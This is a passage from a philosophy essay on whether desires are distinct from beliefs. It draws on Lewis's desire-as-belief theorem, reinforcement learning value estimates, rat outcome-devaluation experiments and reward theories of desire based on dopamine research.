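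Lewis anticipated this and thought it too easy. For any value of V(A) from 0 to 1, we can nearly always find some proposition with a matching credence, but we have no reason to think it is the proposition that A is good. Hájek and Pettit agree that a useful version needs a fuller account of what "good" means. They also consider the objection that people who disagree about whether something is good would only be reporting different attitudes. They answer that if we assume our minds work alike, a difference in attitude suggests that one of us has gone wrong, which gives us something to argue about.

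Their most promising example is "right". Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think that the right act for someone is the one with the greatest expected goodness according to her own credences. What "right" picks out then changes with her credences, although goodness itself stays objective. But if the woman knows her credences and values, she can work out which act is right and be certain of it. Her credence that visiting is right will then be 1 or 0, while her desire to visit could have any strength. The example therefore explains how what "right" picks out could shift, but not why a credence about what is right should match the strength of a desire.

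### What the theorem adds to Smith's argument

Bromwich's reply showed that the teleological argument can't exclude a belief that also sets a goal. Lewis's theorem is about how credences and values change when someone learns something, and it doesn't use the idea of direction of fit. Its conclusion is that no fixed belief about goodness could always change in step with a desire. If the theorem works, it gives Humeans a reason to distinguish desires from such beliefs that doesn't depend on a metaphor or on how we define "desire".

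However, the theorem rules out very little. The equation is only one way to state desire-as-belief, and a poor one, as the case of Ann and Bob shows. The proof does not refute Price's version. The theorem is also not about what causes people to act, so we can't conclude from it that the teacher needed something besides her belief to keep her at her desk.

The theorem does not clearly favour Humeans either. Bradley and Stefánsson read the equation as a claim about what rationality requires, and they quote Smith's remark that a Humean can accept that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to occur together. If "A is good" means that a person would want A if she were fully rational, the theorem also counts against an exact match between her desires and the beliefs that Smith thinks should shape them. Smith and his opponents could both adopt a conditional version of the equation, as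 Price did.

### Desires as perceptions of value

Some philosophers who connect desire with goodness think that a desire is more like a perception than a belief. Lauria and Deonna (2017) describe Graham Oddie's version in their *Introduction* to a collection on desire. On his view, for Juliet to long for Kyoto is just for Kyoto to appear good to her. Baker lists Dennis Stampe, T. M. Scanlon and Sergio Tenenbaum among those who hold similar views. The main advantage of these views is that they help explain temptation. A cigarette can go on looking good to Sally after she has judged that smoking is worthless, just as an optical illusion can persist after we have judged it to be an illusion.

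Gregory objects that our desires often follow our beliefs rather than appearances. He saw a trailer for *Conan the Barbarian* that made the film look thrilling, but he had heard it was terrible and didn't much want to see it. *The King's Speech* looked dull, but he had heard it was excellent and wanted to see it. He thinks other people's opinions can change what we want but don't normally change how things appear. The examples are convincing about wanting to see a film, though the *Conan* trailer may still have given him some inclination to go. McCormack (2023) defends the perceptual view in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*.

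Baker doubts that we need either theory. Humeans can explain temptation simply by saying that wanting a thing and judging it good can vary independently. He also observes that "Smoking is not at all good, but I intend to smoke" may sound irrational, but it makes sense, unlike "It is raining, but I don't believe it". If intending to do something involved judging it good, we might expect the two sentences to sound equally strange.

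The perceptual view would also give rationalists less than they need. If the teacher's desire is an appearance of value rather than a belief, she could believe that she ought to mark the papers even if marking them had no appeal for her at all. Rationalists would still have to explain how that belief could move her.

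## Which part of a reward learner plays the role of desire?

We can't look inside the teacher to check whether she has a desire as well as a belief about her promise. Computer systems that learn from reward are easier to inspect, because their designers chose the quantities in them. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how such systems improve by trial and error, and psychologists and neuroscientists use its methods to explain how animals and people choose. If pursuing a goal takes a belief and a separate desire, a system that learns to press a lever for food should contain something like each.

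### How a system learns from reward

Haas's *Reinforcement learning* explains the basic ideas to philosophers of mind. A learner, which computer scientists call an agent whether or not it has a mind, interacts with an environment. At each step it is in some state, such as standing in front of a lever, and takes an action, such as pressing the lever. It then receives a reward, a number that may be positive, negative or zero, and enters a new state. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. The learner's task is to find a policy that brings the most total reward.

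An action can be worth taking even if it brings no reward itself. In Haas's example, drinking coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, but grinding has a high expected value because it is a step towards the coffee. A value estimate is a learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. Most methods discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later.

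Q-learning, a widely used method, stores a value estimate for each action in each state. After every action it changes one estimate by this rule:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

- s is the state the learner was in, and a is the action it took there.
- Q(s,a) is its estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking a in s. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old estimate.
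- r is the reward it has just received.
- s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate for any action a′ available there.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, between 0 and 1.
- α (alpha) is the learning rate, also between 0 and 1, which determines how far the estimate moves.

The part in square brackets is the prediction error. It compares the old estimate with the sum of the reward that arrived and the best estimate of what is still to come.

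Suppose a simulated rat starts with an estimate of 0 for pressing a lever. Each press brings food, a reward of 1, and no later reward follows, so the term with γ is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first press raises the estimate to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. The second raises it to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, and the third to 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.875. If the estimate for leaving the lever alone is 0, a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will press the lever.

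Suppose the rat has to press the lever and then walk to a tray to get the food. On the first round, only the estimate for walking to the tray rises, to 0.5, because pressing brought no reward and led to a state where every estimate was still zero. On the second round, pressing leads to a state whose best action has an estimate of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the estimate for pressing rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes this as passing credit for a reward back through the actions that led to it. A Q-learner can therefore come to prefer an action that brings nothing now over one that brings a small reward at once.

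### Reward as a cause of desire

The simulated rat's reward doesn't behave like a goal on Smith's definition. A goal persists while it is unmet and disposes the agent to act, whereas the reward is a number that arrives after the press, changes an estimate and doesn't persist. In their standard textbook, which Haas quotes, Sutton and Barto equate an agent's goals with maximising the total reward it can expect, but nothing in the simulated rat represents reward as a thing to get.

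*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares a certain kind of reward learner to an agent with desires and a little demon who edits them. Whenever the agent wants something more or less than the reward warrants, the demon adjusts her desires to reduce the difference. The agent desires things in the world as she understands it, and the demon uses reward only to adjust those desires. Suppose that someone learns as a child that sweets predict certain rewards, and learns as an adult that certain signals in her brain predict the same ones. She need not start wanting the signals, because the sweets already predict the rewards and no error is left to correct. On this picture, reward explains why she has the desire but isn't the desire itself, just as the teacher's upbringing may have given her her concern for promises but isn't that concern.

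The case for identifying desire with reward is stronger for animals than for computer systems, where the designer decides what earns a reward. Some philosophers identify the two in animals based on brain research. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, notes that nobody awards points to an animal, so its own nervous system must somehow assign reward to what it senses, such as the taste of an apple. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, discuss proposals that animals track their current internal states and the states they should be in. If something like this is right, the stored target is a better candidate for a desire than the reward. A target level of water persists when the animal is short of water, and the shortage leads it to drink.

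### Two readings of the value estimate

The value estimate is harder to classify. It responds to experience much as a belief does. If the lever stops delivering food, the rat's estimate of 0.875 falls to about 0.44 after one more press and to about 0.22 after two. But on the Humean theory, a belief about the lever would move the rat only if the rat also wanted food. The estimate moves the rat without a separate desire, since the rat presses because its estimate for pressing is higher than its estimate for not pressing.

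In slides for a talk, de Font Reaulx defends evidentialism, the view that reward signals are evidence about a quantity of "basic value" that minds represent as the thing to maximise. On this view, a value estimate looks like a belief, because it is an expectation about that quantity and a surprising reward changes it as surprising evidence changes a belief. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* supports a similar idea by noting that people often say they thought they wanted something until they tried it and found it disappointing. This suggests that we have beliefs about our own values and revise them, but those beliefs could be about our desires without being the desires themselves.

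Haas treats the same quantity as desire. On her valuational theory, to desire something is to attribute reward or expected value to it, at a level below conscious thought. She includes expected value so that the theory covers wanting things as means, such as wanting to grind the beans. She also considers replacing desire altogether with the technical notions of reward and expected value.

In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett argues that creatures could have evolved simple preferences before they had anything like beliefs. As a sort of existence proof, he offers reward learners that rank the available actions in each state, as preferences do, but have no stored model of the world. He acknowledges that such systems often receive a good deal of information they don't have to work out themselves. A chess program that learns from reward, for example, is usually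 given the position of every piece and doesn't have to tell a bishop from a pawn by looking. His argument therefore shows that a learner can rank actions without a stored model, but the learner still has to register which state it is in.

Both readings get something right, because the estimate has a different content in each. As a prediction, it says that pressing will bring about 0.875 in reward, and this content has only the direction of fit of belief. If pressing brings a reward of 1, the estimate rises, and the rat doesn't try to reduce the reward to 0.875. As a source of action, the estimate has a content something like "press". Bromwich distinguished two contents in this way to answer the charge that besires are incoherent, and the value estimate shows that such a state can be built.

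It is less clear that the estimate sets a goal. Ward requires a directive representation to help achieve the same outcome in varying conditions, but the estimate for pressing in one state can only lead to a press in that state. A whole table of estimates fits this requirement better. A Q-learner that has explored every part of a maze will head for the food from any starting point, although no single entry in its table is about reaching the food. If anything in such a system sets the goal of getting food, it is the table as a whole.

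The estimate also combines how likely a reward is, which is a matter for belief, with how good it would be, which is a matter for desire. A lever that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a lever that gives a reward of 1 half the time both lead to estimates of around 0.5. We can't recover the likelihood and the value from that number, and the learner doesn't record them separately. The Humean claim that belief and desire are distinct requires that one could change without the other, but this learner has only one number to change.

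### Goals that come from a history of learning

A learner's policy may be neither a belief nor a desire. Engineers sometimes train a system until it performs well enough and then let it run on a fixed policy. In the simplest case, the policy lists which action to take in each state. It predicts nothing, so it can't be false, and experience no longer changes it. It also doesn't represent an outcome for the system to bring about. We could read each line as an instruction, but that wouldn't make the policy a desire, since we could read a doorbell's wiring the same way.

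Butlin nevertheless thinks that a system with a fixed policy can be an agent with goals. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action, on which a bird that learns to eat red pellets is acting when it pecks at one, because it has learned to peck when in an internal state that goes with red pellets. Butlin objects that, on this account, systems that merely classify images are agents too. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, learned to put pictures into 1,000 categories by comparing its answers with the correct labels. It meets Dretske's conditions because it learned to answer "panda" when in an internal state that goes with pictures of pandas, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

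AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to choose an answer for its effect on later pictures. A reward learner's actions do affect its next state, and its learning method makes use of this. Butlin therefore proposes that an agent is something whose outputs come from a learning process sensitive to how useful they are over a whole series of interactions. An agent need not represent consequences explicitly. Butlin counts a system that learns by Monte Carlo control as an agent, although it only averages the total reward that followed each action on past occasions and does not record which states the actions led to.

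By this standard, the system with a fixed policy is an agent because of how it got the policy. Suppose engineers trained another system to copy its behaviour exactly, by showing it the correct action for every state. Butlin denies that the copy would be an agent. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) makes the related argument that a reward learner can have intent without planning.

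Butlin's account plausibly explains why we say that the learner, unlike AlexNet, is trying to get something. But if he is right, there is reason to doubt Smith's second premise, that to have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit. On Butlin's account, the goal belongs to the whole system because of its history, and no present state needs to represent it. Smith could reply that this is a different sense of "goal". For him, motivating reasons are psychological states, and the original system and its copy may be in the same state when they press the same button. That reply seems right, but it means that a system can learn to pursue something without having a motivating reason in Smith's sense.

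### Learners with a model of the world

The methods discussed so far are model-free, meaning the system acts on stored values or a stored policy without working out what an action will lead to. A model-based learner does work this out. Butlin's example is R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of the state to expect after each action and another of the reward to expect in each state. It calculates a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the action that begins the most rewarding sequence.

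For the lever, one table lists food as the result of pressing, and the other gives food a value of 1. These look much more like a belief and a desire. If the lever breaks, the learner stops expecting food from it but still values food at 1, and if its model includes another lever that delivers food, it can go straight to that one. Similarly, the woman who finds the shop shut still wants milk and tries somewhere else. In the model-free rat, the number for pressing falls when the lever breaks, and the rat has no separate value for food that would lead it to look elsewhere.

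In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reward learners in general meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, while those that use a model to search ahead can also do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. This distinction suits a Humean well, since Smith's argument is about agents who act for reasons.

The match is still imperfect, because R-Max learns both tables from experience. If food turns out to bring a reward of 0.6, the entry for food is corrected from 1 to 0.6, just as a mistaken belief would be. The valuation looks more like a desire when it depends on the learner's needs. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* suggests that in animals one part of the brain predicts whether a plan will lead to eating, while another makes such plans more attractive when the animal is hungry and less attractive when it is full.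 Hunger can make food more attractive without any earlier estimate having been wrong.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that an agent's description of the world and its evaluation of the world arise together from its goals. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes there as the same. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to distinguish the routes that pass her favourite café from those that don't. This is a good reason to think that goals affect which distinctions a model contains. But whether a particular route passes the café doesn't depend on what she wants, so a Humean can accept the point and still say that her model and her goals are different states.

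### Devaluing the food

Model-free and model-based learners may press the lever equally often, so we need a test to tell them apart. In outcome devaluation, experimenters make the reward unattractive and then check whether the animal still works for it. Suppose the simulated rat eats the same food away from the lever and becomes ill, so the food is now worth −1. We then bring back the lever.

| | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
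|---|---|---|
| Value of pressing after training | 0.875 | 1 |
| Value of pressing after devaluation | 0.875 | −1 |
| Value of not pressing | 0 | 0 |
| Next choice | Presses | Doesn't press |

The model-based learner already knows that pressing brings food, and it combines this with the food's new value. The model-free learner can change its number for pressing only by pressing again, because the illness followed eating, not a press. If its next press delivers the bad food, the number falls to 0.875 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.875) = −0.0625, and the learner stops pressing. Experimenters run the test in extinction, where pressing delivers nothing, so that an animal without a model can't learn from the bad food during the test.

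The calculation also raises a problem for counting model-free value estimates as desires for means, as Haas's theory seems to do. Someone who wants to grind coffee beans only because she wants coffee will lose interest in grinding once she no longer wants coffee. But a model-free learner's value estimate for grinding would stay high, because it contains no information about what the grinding was for. The estimate therefore resembles an instrumental desire only while the learner's end stays the same.

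### What Adams and Dickinson's rats did

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran this test on real rats. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food and also received another type whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and a control group an aversion to the other food. They did this by injecting the rats with lithium chloride to make them ill, according to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*.

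In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less in extinction than the control rats. Illness can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill, and a later test confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. The lever delivered no food in extinction, so the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing now brought something nasty. They must have learned in training which food the lever produced and used this when the food lost its appeal, which a learner that stored only a single number for pressing could not have done.

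Later experiments complicate this picture. Balleine and Dickinson had found that, after a single illness, rats kept pressing for sugar solution unless they had tasted it again before the test. It seems the rats had to find out that they now disliked it. Balleine and colleagues then trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pressing a lever and pulling a chain, for sugar solution. Half became ill immediately after the session and half six hours later, a delay that had prevented an aversion in previous experiments. The next day, the rats that had become ill immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the groups didn't differ on the first. In another experiment, all the rats became ill immediately, and tasting the solution again reduced the first action but not the second.

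Balleine and colleagues conclude that the value the rats have experienced controls the earlier action, while a more automatic process influences the action next to the reward. Robert Rescorla had found that rats avoided the action that used to produce the spoiled food even without tasting that food again. But his rats could reach the food without first pushing open a panel, so the action he measured was closer to the reward.

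Hunger works in a similar way. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated the finding that making rats less hungry has no detectable effect on their lever pressing in extinction unless they have already eaten the food pellets while less hungry. A model-free learner with separate numbers for pressing when hungry and when full could also learn to press less when full, but it would have to press the lever while full to learn this. The rats only had to eat the pellets. Eating changed how they valued the food, and they combined this with what they knew about the lever.

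These results are good evidence that rats have one state about what the lever does and another about how much the food is worth to them. But the second state could still be a kind of belief. The rats changed their valuation when they tasted the food, as we would expect if it were an opinion about how good the food is. A Humean can say that a rat wants pleasant tastes and has learned that this food no longer provides them, while a supporter of desire-as-belief can say that the rat's desire just is its estimate of the food's goodness. Devaluation experiments don't settle which description is right.

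### When does wanting the food stop mattering?

Adams discovered that long training could make rats insensitive to devaluation, and other researchers repeatedly replicated the result. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the standard pattern, in which rats with moderate training press less once the food is devalued, while rats with extensive training press as much as the controls. Many researchers take this to show that behaviour starts out goal-directed and later becomes a habit, which they often explain as a switch from model-based to model-free control. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the experiment with a food worth 1 in training and −1 after poisoning, and treats the switch as a trade-off between a fast process and an accurate one.

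One experiment closely matches the calculation for the model-free rat. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press for sucrose pellets when they encountered a particular stimulus. Some then developed an aversion to the pellets. In extinction, when pressing produced no pellets, these rats pressed as much as rats without the aversion. They pressed less than the others once the levers delivered pellets again, so they did dislike the pellets, but this didn't affect their pressing until then.

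But the amount of training is a poor guide to when this will happen. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) stated their result in their title, *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol still pressed less after drinking their fill, both after 50 sessions and after at least 100. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found that rats can also be insensitive early in training. They showed no devaluation effect after two or eight sessions, a clear one after sixteen, and a weaker one after extended training. The type of food can matter too. In a small experiment in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, five rats working for sugar solution became insensitive, while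 five working for grain pellets did not.

The evidence for people is weaker still. In the best-known study, patterns on a screen signalled that pressing a left or right key would earn M&Ms or Fritos. One group trained for a single session and another for six sessions over three days. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, and the experimenters tested whether they still pressed the key for it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes this as the only method that had produced habits in healthy people through overtraining. It also reports five failures to produce such habits, including attempts to replicate that study.

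Those failures don't show that people have no habits, since a few days with a keyboard may not be enough to form one. But some of the apparent successes are also doubtful. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that if the procedure doesn't make the outcome unattractive enough, researchers will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Someone who still wants another M&M has an ordinary reason to press the key. A failed devaluation test is therefore weaker evidence about the mind than a passed one. *Hierarchical Action Control* also warns that it is not straightforward to show that an action is a habit.

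### Heyes and Dickinson's criteria

In a 1990 paper, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to decide when an animal's behaviour should be explained in terms of belief and desire. As *GOALIATH* summarises their proposal, there must be evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour is related to the outcome (the belief criterion) and evidence that it wants the outcome (the desire criterion).

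Devaluation tests the desire criterion. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes contingency degradation, which is one test of the belief criterion. After an animal has learned to press for food, the experimenters deliver the same food whether or not it presses, and it usually presses less. By itself this is weak evidence of a belief, because a model-free learner would do the same. Once food arrives either way, the value it assigns to not pressing rises until pressing no longer has an advantage. A rat that stops pressing for a devalued food in extinction, when no food is delivered, provides better evidence of both belief and desire, since it must know which food pressing produced and dislike that food.

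Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the tests. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal predicted food, and so pecked at the signal. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the bird pecked. The pecking died out because the signal no longer predicted food. Once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the signal again and the pecking returned. The bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have discouraged it, but instead this started it pecking again.

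Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can refute the claim that an animal has a certain belief, because we can always change our other assumptions. Heyes and Dickinson agree in their reply, and give the example of rats trained to get sugar solution while hungry. When these rats become thirsty instead, they don't change their behaviour unless they have previously drunk the solution while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the rats had no desire for the solution. But Heyes and Dickinson insist that explanations in terms of belief and desire must be able to fail, or we would have to accept them for sunflowers that turn towards the light.

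### How far belief and desire extend

We could describe every reward learner as wanting food and believing that pressing the lever will get it. This description predicts a model-free rat's behaviour well until the food is devalued, when the rat keeps pressing even though the description predicts that it will stop. For a model-based learner, the description also predicts what happens when only the lever's effect or only the food's value changes, because separate parts of the system correspond to the belief and the desire. Belief and desire therefore describe how model-based learners work, but are only a convenient summary of what model-free learners do in familiar conditions.

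We can't always tell which kind of system we have from the name of its learning method. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports that a system trained by a model-free method developed an internal planning procedure that nobody had built in. To find out whether a system keeps what it expects separate from what it values, we have to examine what it has learned or test how it responds to changes.

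This doesn't refute the Humean theory, because a Humean can say that a purely model-free learner doesn't act for reasons. But Smith infers from the complex behaviour of animals such as sharks that they have intrinsic desires and means-end beliefs, and this weakens his inference, because model-free learning can produce quite complex behaviour without either. Smith also holds that every action has a motivating reason. Suppose a woman stops at the shop on her way home, as she does every evening, although she bought milk at lunchtime and wants nothing else. If a stored value or policy made her stop, either this wasn't an action, or she acted without a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it.

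## What do theories of the brain imply about direction of fit?

The devaluation experiments left open whether a rat's valuation of food is a desire or a sort of belief, and some philosophers hope that brain research will help. They look for whatever in the brain produces the effects of desire, such as action, pleasure and learning, and ask what kind of state it is. Their answers fit Smith's picture less well than a Humean might expect. According to one theory, motivation is an effect of desire and not part of its nature. Another implies that desires can be correct or incorrect, and a third is meant to explain action by predictions alone.

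### What the brain treats as a reward

Timothy Schroeder proposed the reward theory of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On this theory, you want something if your brain treats it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a kind of learning that makes you more likely to repeat what you just did. In their example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back as his partner approaches, and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile was a reward for him, probably because it showed his partner's approval, which he wants for its own sake.

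People still have desires when they are asleep, so a desire can't be the learning signal. Schroeder identifies a desire with a lasting feature of the reward system's organisation that lets thoughts or perceptions of the desired thing set off the signal.

Motivation is then an effect that desires usually have but could lack. Quinn's man with the radios is disposed to switch them on, but he doesn't want them on unless his brain treats their being on as a reward. A desire can also keep its strength while its effects vary. A very sleepy mother may be less disposed to act for her child's benefit, although she cares about the child just as much. On this theory, the same could be true of Russell, who couldn't get out of bed for his son's wedding. But the theory also implies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that a creature could have desires even if it were unable by nature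 to move or feel. Strawson's Weather Watchers can't act either, but they have feelings about the weather. Schroeder can accept this implication because he thinks scientists discover what desire is, as chemists discovered what water is.

### Dopamine and surprise

Certain neurons deep in the brain seem to carry the learning signal by releasing dopamine, a chemical messenger. According to Schroeder, dopamine spikes when an animal gets more reward than it expected, dips when it gets less, and stays at baseline when it gets what it expected. This signal is the prediction error that a Q-learner uses to correct its estimates.

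*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes an influential experiment that Wolfram Schultz and colleagues published in 1992. Monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials, their dopamine neurons became more active when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons responded to the light and no longer to the juice.

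Prediction errors explain the change. Suppose the juice is worth 1, with no discounting. An untrained monkey expects 0 and gets 1, so the error is 1 when the juice arrives. In a trained monkey, the light raises the expectation from 0 to 1, so the error is 1 when the light comes on. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice failed to arrive, the error would be 0 − 1 = −1.

Schroeder thinks that the reward system also undermines the view that judgments about reasons are enough to move us. In his chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna 2017), he explains that perception and thought prepare many movements at once. For example, the sight of a friend may prepare both a hug and a handshake. Structures called the basal ganglia hold all of these movements back by default and release one under the combined influence of perception, thought and dopamine. Action therefore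 normally depends on the reward system as well as on perception and thought.

Thought can sometimes produce movement with little help from the current reward signal, but Schroeder argues that the results are not typical actions. Some are prepared movements that break through the inhibition, and these resemble the tics of Tourette syndrome, which feel alien to the people who have them. Others are habits, which the basal ganglia release because of past training.

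A rationalist might answer that the reward signal is itself a judgment about reasons. Schroeder objects by pointing to Parkinson's disease, which kills the dopamine cells and makes it hard to start an action or switch to a new one. The most severe cases cause paralysis, yet patients don't change what they say about their reasons. If the signals were judgments, a paralysed patient would have lost her judgments about what she has most reason to do, whatever she said.

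This is good evidence that judging that you have a reason isn't enough to make you act. But a paralysed patient surely still wants to move, so wanting isn't enough either. A rationalist can say that beliefs and desires both need working dopamine cells to produce action, just as they need a working spinal cord. Schroeder's stronger point is that colours and tastes can activate the reward system without any thought about reasons, as when someone lingers in front of an abstract painting. That counts against the view that every desire is a belief about reasons, but it leaves open the possibility that the teacher's belief about her promise made keeping it rewarding to her for the first time.

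According to the reward theory, as for Hume, desires are neither true nor false. But the theory doesn't support Smith's third premise, that to be in a state that the world must fit is to desire. The man with the radios is in such a state but, on this theory, may have no desire. At best, the premise is usually true of creatures with brains like ours.

### Expecting a reward and getting one

Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system, but disagrees about which states. The system tracks both received and expected reward. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with its capacity to register received reward, whereas Pober identifies them with its expectations of reward.

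Pober gives two examples. Marge is sure she will hate frogs' legs but tries them to avoid upsetting her host, and she loves them. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it much too sweet. The original theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frogs' legs all along and that Homer didn't want the Milky Way. Its defenders can say that Marge wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frogs' legs do, while Homer wanted a certain taste and was wrong about where to find it. Pober grants that this is possible, but it is much more natural to say that Homer wanted the Milky Way and that Marge came to want frogs' legs after tasting them.

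His main objection is that the brain registers a reward too late to explain why the monkey pressed the lever. Desires move people to get things they don't yet have, but the brain registers a reward only when it arrives. The monkey's expectation rises early enough, when it sees the light. Schroeder could reply that past rewards produced the expectation, but then what he calls desire moves the monkey only indirectly, and the expectation has the motivating role that Humeans assign to desire.

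The choice also affects how we judge addicts such as Amy. Drugs seem to inflate the reward system's prediction of how rewarding the next dose will be. Arpaly and Schroeder infer that an addict's motivation is out of proportion to her desire, and that she is therefore less blameworthy. For Pober, the inflated prediction is her desire, so her motivation is in proportion to it and this excuse fails.

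Arpaly and Schroeder had already rejected the idea that desires are expectations, because desires, unlike predictions, are not true or false. Pober replies with the philosopher Bence Nanay's distinction between what a representation is about and how someone uses it. The thought that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow can be true or false, whether someone believes it or wants it to be true. Someone who believes it should give it up when she sees a grey sky, while someone who wants it to be true and has a weather machine should switch the machine on.

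The reward system also predicts how rewarding something will be. Homer's system predicted that the Milky Way would be delicious, and it was wrong in the way a belief can be. His desire therefore seems to have two contents, like a Q-learner's value estimate. One is that the bar will be rewarding, which should match the facts. The other is that he eats it, which he acts to bring about. A besire theorist may welcome this, but it is little help to a rationalist, who needs to show that a belief can motivate, because Pober distinguishes the reward system's expectations from a person's beliefs.

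Both versions of the theory also rely on a disputed account of dopamine. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) proposes that dopamine gives rewards "incentive salience", a motivational pull, and concludes that it is responsible neither for pleasure nor for learning to predict rewards. A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that dopamine also signals novelty and uncertainty, and that 14 percent of midbrain dopamine neurons respond to unpleasant things such as pain, at least when there seems to be some prospect of controlling them. Such a mixed signal would be a poor guide to what an animal wants.

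### Can a desire be incorrect?

According to Carruthers, every desire includes some pleasure as part of how the person represents what she wants. When a woman deciding whether to go out for milk imagines having some, networks in her brain that assess value respond with pleasure or displeasure. This response becomes part of how she represents having milk, and it contributes to her decision. Pleasure represents adaptive value, which is roughly how much something helps an organism survive and reproduce. She doesn't need to think of it in those terms or even be aware of the pleasure. Signals from the gut about sugar and fat, for example, can act as rewards unconsciously.

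Many philosophers instead explain pleasure in terms of desire, and say that a pleasant experience is one we want to have or continue. Carruthers replies that people take pleasure in finishing an onerous task without wanting to continue it or start another.

If pleasure represents value, it can also misrepresent value. For example, a sweet drink may appeal to someone who has already had far too much sugar. Carruthers concludes that desires, like beliefs, have correctness conditions, and that philosophers are wrong to say that desires have world-to-mind fit. He thinks only the intention that results from a decision has this direction. He makes an exception for an automatic urge to move, which he thinks is also part of a desire and leads to action unless something inhibits it.

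The conclusion doesn't follow from correctness conditions alone. On his account, the woman's desire for milk would be incorrect if milk weren't good for her, but an empty fridge doesn't make it incorrect. Smith's contrast between belief and desire is about the empty fridge, and seeing it may not make the thought of milk less appealing to her. Her desire can therefore represent milk as good, correctly or incorrectly, and still dispose her to get some.

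Peter Railton's chapter in the collection edited by Lauria and Deonna helps separate these two kinds of mismatch. He argues that belief and desire both involve expectations, and that both grow stronger or weaker as experience confirms or disappoints those expectations. A lawyer may want for years to become a partner in her firm, then find that being one is much less satisfying than she expected. Her desire weakens because of this disappointment, but it didn't weaken during the years when she wasn't a partner.

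Carruthers's account therefore threatens Smith's view less than it first appears to. If only intentions and urges set goals, Smith can count them as desires in his broad sense. The account doesn't turn desires into beliefs either, since pleasure comes in degrees and, according to Carruthers, desires are not attitudes to propositions.

Evidence that wanting and pleasure can occur separately is more troubling for Carruthers. Rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes, and if Berridge and Robinson are right about dopamine, these rats have lost much of their motivation while keeping the pleasure. He could reply that they have lost only the urge to move. But the more of our behaviour this urge explains, the less plausible it is to treat pleasure as the central part of desire and the urge as an exception.

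### Wanting salt for the first time

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) used rats to test what they describe as the dominant view in addiction neuroscience, that a cue for a reward produces desire simply because of its past association with the reward. Whenever a certain metal lever appeared, the rats received an intensely salty solution in their mouths. They found it disgusting and learned to stay away from the lever. The experimenters then depleted the rats of sodium, which had never happened to them before. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had not tasted salt since the depletion.

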